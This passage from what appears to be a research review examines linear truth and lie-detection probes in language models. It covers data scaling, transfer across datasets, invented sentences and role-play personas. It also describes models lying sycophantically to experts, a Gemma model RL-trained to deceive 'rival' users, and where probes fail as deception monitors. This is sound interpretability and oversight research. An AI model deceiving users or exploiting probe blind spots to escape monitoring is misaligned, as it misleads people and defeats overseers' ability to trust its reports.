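Extending the invented example about several templates shows why the two might have different effects. The shared truth component still has a length of 1, but the component of length 2 now belongs to a relation instead of a template. Random error comes on top, because the sample is finite. If all these parts are at right angles, and the squared error is 400 divided by the total number of sentences, a difference-in-means probe trained on $R$ relations with $n$ sentences each has this cosine with the truth component:

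$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{4}{R}+\dfrac{400}{nR}}}$$

| Relations | Sentences per relation | Total sentences | Cosine with truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.83 |

Using ten times as many sentences about one relation barely helps, because it reduces only the random error. Spreading the original 1,000 sentences over ten relations helps much more. The number of sentences would matter more if the random error were larger or the relation-specific components were weaker.

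### A million sentences from 37 relations

Wu and Wei built their truth set from Wikidata5M to measure the effect of the number of sentences. Each of the 37 relations has one hand-written template, such as "[person] was buried in [place]". Every subject gets a true sentence and a false one whose object comes from another subject in the same relation. The table determines the labels, so no language model writes or judges any of the 1,151,844 sentences.

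To avoid "false" sentences that happen to be true, Wu and Wei chose relations that are nearly one-to-one. Each subject has one object, so any other object makes the sentence false. The term "one-to-one" is slightly misleading because many subjects can share an object, as with the many people who served in the United States Army.

Some of the chosen relations look doubtful by this standard. People can speak several languages or hold two citizenships, and Wikidata may list only one, so a sentence labelled false may be true. Labels can also be out of date. One sentence labelled true states that Katheryn Elizabeth Hudson, the singer Katy Perry, "is married to" Russell Brand, but they divorced in 2012. If 4% of the sentences labelled false were true, even a perfect truth detector would have an error (1 − AUROC) of 0.02.

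Wu and Wei sampled subjects across ten levels of fame, with at most 30,000 per relation, so that famous names would not dominate. They also dropped facts whose subject and object share a word, because the repetition reveals the answer. This rule missed some cases, such as "The given name of Genichi Kawakami is Gen'ichi", where the apostrophe prevents a match. A classifier that sees only the text of one sentence reaches an AUROC of 0.85 on the given-name relation, which Wu and Wei left in the test set.

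They split the data by relation, so the probe never sees the test relations or their templates during training. Every score on this set therefore measures how well the probe transfers to new relations, unlike a score from a random split of the city sentences.

### What more sentences buy

Wu and Wei trained probes on 32 to a million sentences in 20 base models. One kind of probe is a logistic regression on a single token at a single layer, much like the probes described so far. The other, which they call CC++, reads every layer and scores every token. These are the numbers of training sentences that CC++ needed in four of the seven Qwen2.5 models:

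| Model size (parameters) | AUROC of 0.80 | AUROC of 0.85 | AUROC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 310,000 | Not reached | Not reached |
| 3 billion | 3,100 | 8,500 | Not reached |
| 14 billion | 2,100 | 3,700 | 17,000 |
| 72 billion | 480 | 790 | 2,900 |

Larger models generally need fewer sentences to reach 0.80, although the 7-billion-parameter model needed twice as many as the 3-billion one. With a million sentences, the error falls from 0.18 in the smallest model to 0.056 in the largest.

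Wu and Wei summarise these results with two formulas. If $N$ is the model's size in billions of parameters and $D$ is the number of training sentences, the lowest error that more data can reach is about

$$F(N)=0.147\,N^{-0.216},$$

and the error with $D$ sentences is

$$E(N,D)=F(N)+\big(0.5-F(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400+D\sqrt N}.$$

The error starts at 0.5, the rate expected from guessing, and falls towards $F(N)$. Doubling the model's size lowers this limit by about 14%. In the other four model families, the reduction ranges from 7% to 24%.

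For the 14-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts an error of 0.28 with 1,000 sentences and 0.21 with 2,000. Adding 1,000 sentences lowers the predicted error by only 0.003 when there are already 10,000, and by less than 0.0001 when there are already 100,000. These figures are approximate, because the formula's predictions typically differ from the measured Qwen2.5 errors by about 0.03.

The single-token probe needs less data than CC++ to get close to its own limit, and it beats CC++ until the training set reaches roughly 10,000 to 30,000 sentences, depending on the model. At a million sentences, the two differ by less than 0.005 in the two largest models. Replacing the linear part of the single-token probe with a small neural network doesn't help either, changing its AUROC by an average of −0.001 across 13 models.

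The improvement comes mostly from more facts about the same relations. With 30 training relations of equal size, 32 random sentences would cover about 20 of them, and 300 would cover nearly all. Yet going from hundreds to thousands of sentences still clearly improves performance on relations outside the training set. This fits the invented formula, where extra sentences matter more once many relations have diluted the specific components.

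The remaining limit probably comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A small model may not have learned which branch of the military Bruce Darnell served in, in which case no probe could recover the answer. Tests on OLMo-3 7B, whose developers released checkpoints from its training, support this explanation. With a million sentences, the single-token probe's error was 0.286 early in the model's training, 0.151 at the end of the first stage and 0.111 in the released model.

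Results on a second dataset suggest the same thing. Wu and Wei asked the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model to judge the sentences and kept only the pairs it got right, about 12%. They turned these into short conversations in which a user states the claim and the assistant agrees. On this set, CC++ reached an AUROC of 0.95 in the models with 14 billion parameters or more, which it never did on the full truth set. The conversations differ from plain sentences in other ways, so easier facts may not be the only reason for the higher score.

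The study doesn't show whether adding relations makes a probe more general, because it never varies the number of relations while keeping the number of sentences fixed. It also doesn't test probes on truth data from other researchers. All 37 templates are affirmative, so even a million sentences can't show whether a probe relies on association or likelihood rather than truth.

### Forty-one datasets instead of one

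An earlier study, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), increased variety instead, collecting 49 datasets that cover 17 types of task. The collection includes Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and CounterFact, but most datasets pair a question or exercise with a right or wrong answer. The tasks range from arithmetic to judging whether a film review is positive. The main probes read selected attention heads (components inside a model's layers) in LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

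Liu and colleagues trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested them on eight datasets from three other tasks (short factual questions, news summaries and sentence completion). For comparison, they also trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone.

| Training data | Test data | Logistic regression | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 82% | 77% |
| TruthfulQA | Eight other datasets | 54% | 51% |
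| 41 datasets | The same eight | 69% | 70% |
| All 49 datasets | The same eight | 79% | 72% |

The probe trained only on TruthfulQA lost more than 25 points on other datasets and did little better than guessing. Surface cues in TruthfulQA's answers, such as the frequent negations in true ones, may partly explain the loss. Training on 41 datasets recovered more than half of it. The probe trained on these datasets did modestly better than asking the model directly whether each answer was correct, which gave 65% accuracy. In the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, the probe's advantage was only about 1 point.

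Accuracy generally increased as the researchers added training tasks. Each new task also brought more examples, but the variety of tasks is the more likely cause, because extra examples alone made little difference. Ten examples per dataset gave about the same accuracy as 800, even though the total rose from 410 to almost 33,000.

However, the method needs more than ten labelled examples per dataset, because it also uses 100 validation examples from each one to decide which attention heads to read. A researcher with no labelled data would need to label about 4,500 examples for the 41 datasets.

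The last row of the table also calls for caution. When the training data include the test datasets' own training examples, logistic regression gains 10 points, much of it on news summaries. On one summary dataset, its accuracy rises from 64% to 90%. GPT-4 wrote the false summaries in that dataset and the true ones came from the original dataset, so the probe may have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. Difference-in-means gains only 2 points on that dataset and about 1 on average.

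Liu and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Wu and Wei's, where thousands of sentences still helped. One explanation is that noisy labels and large changes of format limited accuracy to around 70% whatever the number of examples. Gekhman and colleagues' probes on hidden facts also needed few examples. Going from 250 to 500 questions for each of four relations made little difference, but the training and test questions covered the same relations.

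### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues tested how far variety helps when the new text involves lying. They began with five kinds of truth:

| Kind | Example of a true or acceptable statement |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level. |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. |
| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. |
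| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information. |

The ethical examples come from an existing collection. For the other four kinds, the language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then turned them into false ones by negating them, changing a number or substituting wrong information. The researchers removed poor examples by hand, leaving about 1,200 statements of each kind.

This gives more natural variety than a table, but less control. Some false statements are true ones with "not" added, so the word itself is a clue to falsehood. If a third of the false statements contained "not" and no true ones did, detecting the word would give an AUROC of 0.67. The probes do much better. For example, one trained on definitional truth reaches 0.99 on empirical truth. Still, a script that negated true and false sentences equally often would have avoided the problem.

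To create examples of sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues first gave the model a science exam question and treated its answer as its belief. They then asked again, adding the biography of an expert who states a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the reply as a lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert states the model's original answer and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot tell the lie from the honest reply by detecting agreement.

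Some of these switches could be sincere, since an uncertain model might reasonably defer to a physics professor. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched in 8.5% of cases, and more often when it was less confident. Ying and colleagues therefore kept only examples where the model had been confident. In a second version, they kept only examples where its original answer was right. The results were similar.

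The other new set, expectation-inverted lying, puts Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences after an instruction to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Following the instruction counts as honest, so false sentences are labelled honest and true ones are labelled lies. A probe that responded only to literal truth would score close to 0 on these labels, and one that responded to this kind of honesty would score close to 1.

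In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth work well on the other four, but their AUROC is only about 0.55 on both sycophantic lying and expectation-inverted lying. Probes based on earlier methods, including Marks and Tegmark's, also fail on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scores about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it usually ranks false statements above true ones.

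The probe trained on all the data does about as well on each kind of data as the best probe for that kind. To do so, it must score a true sentence high in an ordinary conversation and low after the instruction to be dishonest, so it isn't responding only to whether the sentence is true.

Its success also doesn't prove that all the kinds share one feature. If each kind had its own direction, and activations for the other kinds barely varied along it, a probe that summed the directions could do well on every kind. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why their general direction didn't make the model's answers more accurate.

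To look for more structure, they trained a probe on all the data, removed its direction from the activations and repeated the process. They found five directions, at right angles to one another, that separate honest from dishonest examples across the whole collection. After removing these and other directions shared by several kinds of example, they found further directions that worked for only one kind and performed close to chance on the rest. This is good evidence that specific directions exist. The evidence for a truly general one is weaker, because different sums of specific directions could also be at right angles to one another.

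Chat training appears to make probes transfer less well to lying. In the base versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, they reached only 0.59 and 0.62. The Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only when the researchers constrained the probes' weights more strongly.

### Why a similarity score predicts transfer

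The weighted cosine that closely predicted transfer in Ying and colleagues' study is called the Mahalanobis cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) explains mathematically why it predicted transfer so well.

Suppose true and false examples are equally common, and a probe's scores are bell-shaped with the same spread in both groups. Let $s$ be the gap between the two average scores for the transferred probe, in standard deviations, and $z$ the same gap for the best possible linear probe on the test data. Then the weighted cosine between the two probes and the transferred probe's AUROC are

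$$\cos_\Sigma=\frac{s\sqrt{4+z^2}}{z\sqrt{4+s^2}},\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

Both depend only on $s$ once the test data are fixed. With $z=4$, which gives the best probe an AUROC of nearly 1, the formulas produce these values:

| Gap $s$ | Weighted cosine | AUROC | 0.5 + half the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
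| 2 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last two columns nearly match, so the relationship is close to a straight line. This follows from how the two quantities are defined, and would hold for any property that linear probes can detect this well. The cosine has limited practical use because calculating it requires a good probe for the new kind of text, and therefore labelled examples of that text. A researcher who has those labels could use them to test the old probe instead.

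### Sentences, relations or new kinds of text

*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests the number of examples and their variety separately, although its probes detect deception rather than false statements. It trains 640 probes on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with examples from up to 28 families of scenarios, half of them honest and half deceptive. More examples help every probe, but at a fixed 15,000 examples, the number of families changes the average AUROC by at most 0.015. More families help most at 6,000 examples, and mainly compared with using a single family.

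At 39,000 examples, only the sets of 14 and 28 families are large enough to compare, and they differ by at most 0.005. The invented formula also predicts a small gain between those sizes. Without random error, the cosine rises from 0.88 with 14 relations to 0.94 with 28, compared with a rise from 0.45 to 0.65 between one relation and three. The families may also resemble one another more than Liu and colleagues' tasks do.

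More topics may add little if the format stays the same. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) adds 11 synthetic sets of facts to Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and tests the resulting deception probes on separate data. It concludes that such probes detect intent rather than patterns specific to the content. If so, adding facts about rivers to facts about cities would barely help a probe catch a deceptive reply.

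How much another 1,000 table-made sentences help therefore depends mostly on how many there already are. For a 14-billion-parameter model, they might raise AUROC on new relations by about 0.07 if there are already 1,000, but they add almost nothing if there are already 100,000. A new kind of text can help much more if it resembles the text the probe will be used on. Ying and colleagues' probes went from about 0.55 on both kinds of lying to strong performance once the training data included examples of them. Variety that doesn't match the target helps less reliably. Liu and colleagues gained 15 points with logistic regression by going from one dataset to 41, but when Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six tasks combined, it still did worse on the seventh than a probe trained on that task.

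Nobody has measured how much adding one more relation helps a probe generalize when the number of sentences stays the same. Wu and Wei's data would make this easy to test. A researcher could train probes on 10,000 sentences drawn from one, three, ten or all of the training relations and score each probe on the same unseen relations, with negated sentences added to the test.

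## Does the probe track truth, or something that usually goes with it?

In sentences generated from tables, truth usually goes with several other properties. "Lima is in Peru" is true, but it is also something that nearly everyone with an opinion believes, that the model learned from its training text, and that the model would output if asked. The first four rows below could come from any set of city sentences. The sentence in the last row has some of these properties but not others.

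| Sentence | True | Widely believed | Fits what the model learned | The model would say it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima is in Peru | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lima is in Japan | No | No | No | No |
| Osaka is in Japan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Osaka is in Peru | No | No | No | No |
| Tacna is in Chile | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Tacna is in Peru, but Chile held it until 1929. The last row is for a hypothetical model that was trained on too much old text and learned that Tacna is in Chile.

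No training method can distinguish the four properties using only the first four rows, because all four have identical labels there. Logistic regression and difference-in-means use only the activations and one column of labels, so each returns the same weights whether the researcher calls that column "true" or "widely believed". Those weights may detect truth well, but the training data can't show that they do.

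Sentences like the one about Tacna can help separate the four candidates. If the probe scores these sentences low, it isn't simply tracking what the model learned or would say. If it scores them high, it isn't simply tracking truth or common belief. Each kind of sentence splits the candidates into only two groups, so separating all four takes at least two kinds. Negated sentences separated truth from association in the same way, because the two agree on sentences without "not".

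### Sentences about things that don't exist

Ordinary training data for a probe contains only true and false sentences. The probe could therefore learn to detect either that the model has information against a sentence or only that the model has no information in favour of it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad can separate these two cases by using sentences with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", because no model has been trained on evidence for or against them.

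Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested three probes trained only on true and false sentences: difference-in-means, a supervised version of principal component analysis, and TTPD, the classifier for which *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy on lies. To let these probes abstain, they added conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled sentences to determine which scores are typical of each class. If a sentence's score was typical of both classes or of neither, they counted the answer as "neither".

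Even with this option, the probes often classified invented sentences as true or false with high confidence. The tests covered 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters.

This failure is only weak evidence against a truth representation. Suppose true sentences have the activation (2, 0), false ones (−2, 0) and invented ones (2, 5). A probe that reads only the first number labels the invented sentences true, although the second number separates them perfectly from the rest. Training on true and false sentences doesn't teach the probe to use the second number, because it is 0 for both. The right answer is also disputed. On Bertrand Russell's account of such sentences, the one about Staakess is false because there is no such city, while on P. F. Strawson's it is neither true nor false.

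Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then included the invented sentences in training. Their method, sAwMIL, fits three detectors, which separate true sentences, false sentences, and sentences that are neither from the rest. It uses every token instead of only the last. It classified all three groups much better and transferred better to other tables. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes the invented sentences, though recurring names and unusual spelling may contribute to it.

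They also conclude that models don't represent truth and falsehood as opposites, because the directions of the "true" and "false" detectors don't point in opposite ways. But the three-way design can produce this result by itself. Put the average true sentence at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average invented one at (0, $h$), with equal numbers of each. The difference-in-means directions for "true against the rest" and "false against the rest" are then $(1.5, -h/2)$ and $(-1.5, -h/2)$, and their cosine is

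$$\frac{h^2-9}{h^2+9}.$$

With $h=3$, the detectors' directions are at right angles (cosine 0), even though truth and falsehood are exact opposites along the first axis. This happens because both detectors also use the second axis to exclude the invented sentences. The finding supports a third signal, but it doesn't show that truth and falsehood are asymmetric.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested the directions by shifting the activation along them at the end of an unfinished sentence, such as "The city of Riga is in". They measured how much more this changed the probability of the right ending than that of a random one. The standardised effect was 0.44 for sAwMIL's "true" direction, 0.41 for TTPD and 0.16 for difference-in-means. But an unfinished sentence isn't true or false, so a direction that makes "Latvia" more likely could have as much to do with recalling the country as with judging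 a claim.

### Regrouping the sentences

A probe's boundary might also depend on how the researcher labels invented and fictional sentences. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this with the same invented sentences and their own sentences about fictional places such as Bikini Bottom. They trained a probe to separate true sentences from everything else. Then they relabelled one group, such as the invented sentences, as true and retrained the probe. The retraction rate is the share of genuinely true test sentences that the original probe accepted and the retrained one rejected.

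As a control, they relabelled random vectors with the same average and spread as real activations. These are the retraction rates when their counts for 21 models are pooled:

| Group relabelled as true | sAwMIL: cities | sAwMIL: drugs | sAwMIL: definitions | Difference-in-means: cities | Difference-in-means: drugs | Difference-in-means: definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 8.8% | 5.7% | 13.3% |
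| Fictional | 2.2% | 1.9% | 5.1% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Random vectors | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% | 40.0% | 53.5% | 78.9% |

With sAwMIL, the boundary barely moves, and the median retraction rate across models stays below 8% in every condition. A version of the study with 16 models reports retraction rates of up to 32.7%, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the details of the study.

Dies and colleagues argue that unfamiliar content generally destabilises truth judgements at least as much as familiar fiction. The sAwMIL counts don't support this well. Fictional cities cause more retractions than invented ones, and random vectors, which have no content, cause about as many as either. Much of the shift in judgements may come just from retraining with some labels changed.

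Difference-in-means is far less stable, because any group added to the true class pulls that class's average towards itself. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe rather than the model, which must be right because relabelling doesn't change the activations. For the same reason, a low retraction rate with sAwMIL shows only that true sentences lie far enough from the boundary for that classifier to keep them on the same side, not that the model's beliefs are stable.

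The sentences that do cross the boundary are often ambiguous, rare or technical. One recurring group involves city names shared by more than one place, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio. We would expect borderline cases like these to cross first if the probe were reading a reasonable but noisy signal of truth.

The models' own answers changed much more. When Dies and colleagues put 100 invented sentences before asking whether a true sentence was correct, about half of the median model's earlier "true" answers about cities changed. With 100 fictional sentences, 27% changed.

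### A premise before the sentence

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten et al., 2025) showed that a premise placed before a statement also shifts a truth probe's output. Some of this shift is appropriate. If a text begins by supposing that Sweden has annexed Oslo, "Oslo is in Sweden" is true within that text, and a good detector should classify it as true. But an unrelated premise about Lima should not affect the output for that statement.

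In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured how often a sentence classified as true keeps that classification when a premise is added. They built sentences of the form "Given x, P", where P is a sentence that the probe classifies as true and x is any other sentence in the same domain that it doesn't classify as false. They trained a separate probe on such conditionals, with labels from a three-valued logic in which a conditional with a true P is true unless x is false. They then calculated the share of premises for which the probability of "true" stayed above a threshold.

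In the median of 12 models, the average sentence about a city kept its classification with 88% of the premises, compared with 71% for drugs and 74% for definitions. A perfect detector would score close to 100% if none of the premises were false. Some probably were false, because the probe that selected them makes mistakes. A "Given..." sentence is also harder to classify than a plain one. The figures therefore reflect both the effect of context on the model and measurement error.

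Differences in how many premises sentences survived aren't just noise. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad compared sentences to which the probe had given similar probabilities of being true. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain, the sentences that survived fewer premises also moved more when someone repeatedly challenged the model in conversation.

### Facts the model learned wrongly

In the sentence about Tacna, the truth differs from what the model learned. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studies such errors by dividing a model's false outputs into two groups. Associated hallucinations come from strong but misleading associations in the training text. Unassociated hallucinations have no such basis, as when a model makes up an answer about something that rarely appears in its training text.

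Unassociated hallucinations formed distinct clusters in the activations and were easy to detect. Associated hallucinations largely overlapped with correct answers, so standard detection methods failed on them. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling learned information rather than whether its output is true.

This counts strongly against treating a probe as a fact-checker, but less strongly against the idea that a probe detects whether the model represents a claim as true. If a model has learned the false claim that Tacna is in Chile as firmly as the true claim that Lima is in Peru, it has no internal basis for telling them apart. An ideal detector of what the model represents as true would therefore score both sentences high.

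Recall also can't fully explain the probes' successes. Models don't usually need to have memorised that 37 + 15 = 52, yet the probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on such sums worked on city sentences. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, Marks suggests that larger models represent more abstract features. That would reconcile these results if accurate recall is more abstract than surface features but less abstract than truth.

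### Playing a character

We can separate what a model has learned from what it would say by asking it to say something false. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* does this with 15 historical personas, including Darwin. For each persona, it compares two sets of 120 claims that are false today. The persona would have believed the claims in one set, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and rejected those in the other.

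The study scales the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers written in character made it identify as the character 98% of the time, but raised the score by only 0.05 for claims the character believed. When challenged, the model defended only 14% of these claims.

Two deeper kinds of training had larger effects. Open Character Training, which trains a written description of the character into the model, raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended 62% of the claims. In a model with emergent misalignment, where narrow harmful training makes a model malicious more generally, the scores of false statements excusing historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

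The small shift in probe scores after ordinary fine-tuning suggests that the probe detects more than the model's upcoming output. Where the scores rose further, the model usually defended the claims more often too, as we might expect if the probe tracks something like belief.

Other details fit this account less well. After fine-tuning, the claims the character believed scored 0.43, so they must have scored about 0.38, more than a third of the way from false to true, before the model adopted any persona. People once asserted many of these claims as fact, so the probe may be responding partly to how often or how confidently a claim appears in text. The persona also had some effect. False claims the character would have believed kept more of their score than false claims the character would have rejected, for all 15 characters under both prompting and fine-tuning.

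The design also has a gap because the claims appear in a user's message. The probe therefore measures how the model, while in character, processes someone else's statement rather than its own assertion.

### A stress test with the model's own answers

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, make this point about the role-play study and test probes on answers that the models wrote themselves. They gave three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a wizard from Harry Potter. They kept only questions that the assistant got right and the character got wrong. This gave 8,916 answers.

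In the basic version of the test, every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt, so a probe can succeed by recognising the prompt. In a stricter version, the true and false answers both follow the character prompt. For instance, a sentence saying the 1969 Moon landing was real appears as the reply of a "staunch conspiracy theorist".

von Klinski and colleagues also built three smaller tests in which truth conflicts with another property:

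- For likelihood, the model plays a game in which false answers earn points. After many rounds, it gives the false answer a higher probability than the true one in every test item.
- For the character's belief, the prompt describes someone called Nora who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but adds that the reply may agree or disagree with this.
- For compliance, the prompt demands a number in square brackets. The true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]".

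One of the probes they tested uses Marks and Tegmark's city and Spanish sentences, both affirmative and negated, and reads the last token of each plain sentence. A chat version puts the same sentences into an assistant's reply to "Please state a fact" and reads the token that ends the reply. Their own probe adds questions such as "Does Oxygen have the symbol O?" after an instruction to always answer "No". They labelled the answer "Yes" as true, although all three models gave "No" more than 99% of the probability. These are the AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B:

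| Test | Plain sentences | Chat version | Chat version with forced wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, different prompts | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Characters, same prompt | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Likelihood | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Character's belief | 0.62 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 0.07 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

The likelihood scores support using table-made training data. Even the plain probe nearly always ranks the true answer above the false one when the model assigns a higher probability to the false one. This doesn't hold for every model. In Gemma 4 31B, the same probe scores only 0.59 on this test.

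Much of the plain probe's weakness on the character tests comes from which token it is applied to. Moving it to the token that ends the reply raises its score on the same-prompt test from 0.61 to 0.90, even without putting its training sentences in the chat format.

The very poor compliance scores don't show that the probes ignore truth. The ranking reverses whenever compliance affects a probe's score more than truth does, as it did for association and truth in negated sentences. To measure the effect of truth separately, the test would also have to include "[13]" and "(11)".

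It's still odd that compliance affects the output of a probe trained on plain sentences with no instructions. von Klinski and colleagues suggest that chat training links compliance with truth, because it teaches models both to follow instructions and to be honest. Running the test on models without chat training would help check this. It's also possible that the model's activations represent a badly formatted answer as a wrong answer.

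The forced wrong answers fix all of these failures in Llama. This is partly by design, because they break the agreement between truth, likelihood and compliance in the training data. The improvement on characters is more informative, since the training data contain no wizards or flat-earthers. That improvement also doesn't depend on the extra table of chemical elements, because forced questions about only cities and Spanish words give almost the same scores.

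In the other two models, the new probe's average score across characters never falls below 0.90, while the chat version drops to 0.22 in Gemma 4 when both answers follow the same prompt. The new probe does worse on some characters, scoring 0.69 on the same test for the British wizard in Gemma 3 27B. Fictional characters are the hardest in all three models, possibly because the models were trained on so much text about these worlds that facts within them are hard to separate from facts about ours.

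A probe can pass the three smaller tests and still fail on another. Another probe in the study reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" In Gemma 4, this probe scores at least 0.99 on all three tests, but only 0.17 when both answers follow the character prompt. Some other property must be causing the low score, and nobody has identified it.

### One set of labels with two meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates the identification problem in a much simpler setting, without a table of facts. The prompt states a secret number, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a letter, and the number each letter stands for changes from trial to trial.

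Suppose we train a probe on ally trials to predict the secret number. In those trials, the secret number is always the same as the answer the model should give, so the probe could equally be predicting that answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. In rival trials, the two are opposites, so if the probe's AUROC for the secret number is $A$, its AUROC for the answer the model should give must be $1-A$, whatever the model does.

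One version of Gemma-2-9B was trained with reinforcement learning to deceive every rival. At its last layer, the probe trained on trials with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on trials with both allies and rivals, with the secret number as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained information about the truth despite the first probe's low score.

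A weighted sum of likelihood and the presence of "not" can't give the truth of both affirmative and negated sentences. Similarly, the successful probe can't have worked by adding up the prescribed answer and the user's role.

The result here also depends on the layer. In the models where the ally-trained probe ends up reversed on rival trials, it ranks those trials perfectly at some earlier layer. Activations near the end of the model probably have more to do with the coming answer.

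Aliasing doesn't always produce a reversal. In versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B that gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret number was, the ally-trained probes scored 0.82 and 0.97 on the truth. When two properties give identical training labels, the labels don't determine which one the probe tracks. That depends on how each model arranges its activations.

Retraining a probe for each prompt can also give misleading results. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe retrained on the ally trials had an AUROC of 0.08 on rivals, while a probe carried over from a reference wording scored 0.99 on the same trials. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, so the usual check on held-out data could not have shown which probe to trust.

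The experiment has limits. The probe trained on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, and it needed labelled cases of deception, which a monitor may not have. Because the prompt states the secret number, the probe may also be reading information copied from the prompt. In a version where the model has to work out the number by comparing two quantities, the probe does no better than guessing up to layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B, then reaches 1.000 by layer 24. Simple copying would not easily explain that delay. But no model reliably deceived rivals in this version, so it doesn't reproduce the most striking result.

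A perfect score does not show that the model uses the probe's direction. Adding the direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always deceived made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths and layers tested.

### A truth representation or a bundle of correlates?

These results have two broad explanations. The model may represent something close to truth, which most probes pick up mixed with other features. Marks and Tegmark favour a view of this kind. Or the model may have no such representation, only features such as association, likelihood, recall and compliance, in which case a probe is a weighted sum of whichever ones fit its training labels.

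If there is a truth representation, removing an unwanted feature from a probe should improve its performance on data unlike its training data. The forced wrong answers removed one such feature, and the probe improved on characters that were not in its training data. Transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words also supports a truth representation, because those tables have few of the usual correlates of truth in common. The role-play study supports it too, because the model's words changed much more than the probe's scores. Gekhman and colleagues' probe sometimes ranked first a correct answer that the model never produced, which would be surprising if probes detected only what a model would say.

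A mixture of features that correlate with truth better explains why the same training data give such different probes in different models. On the test with Nora's private belief, the probe trained on plain sentences scores 0.62 in Llama 3.3 70B, 0.91 in Gemma 3 and 0.001 in Gemma 4. We might expect such differences if each model's probe combined a different mixture of features. This account also predicts that fixing one failure will leave others, as happened with the "Did you lie?" probe, which passed three tests and failed a fourth. It also fits the high scores for outdated beliefs, such as belief in the aether, and the overlap that Cheang and colleagues found between correct answers and learned errors.

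The two accounts are hard to separate. A bundle of correlates can explain a probe that handles both "is in" and "is not in" only if it includes a feature that amounts to "associated, unless negated". It can explain the forced wrong answers only if it includes a feature that doesn't follow the instruction or the likely reply. Each time a single direction keeps working when truth conflicts with a correlate, the supposed correlate behind it has to behave more like truth. The evidence so far seems to favour a real but entangled representation of truth in large models, though it follows what the model has learned rather than the facts themselves.

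Even the best results don't distinguish truth from what the assistant would say by default. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly, so the two always match in their data, and their probe could be detecting either one. To separate them, researchers could test the probe on questions like those from Gekhman and colleagues, where there is evidence that the model has information about the right answer but normally gives a wrong one.
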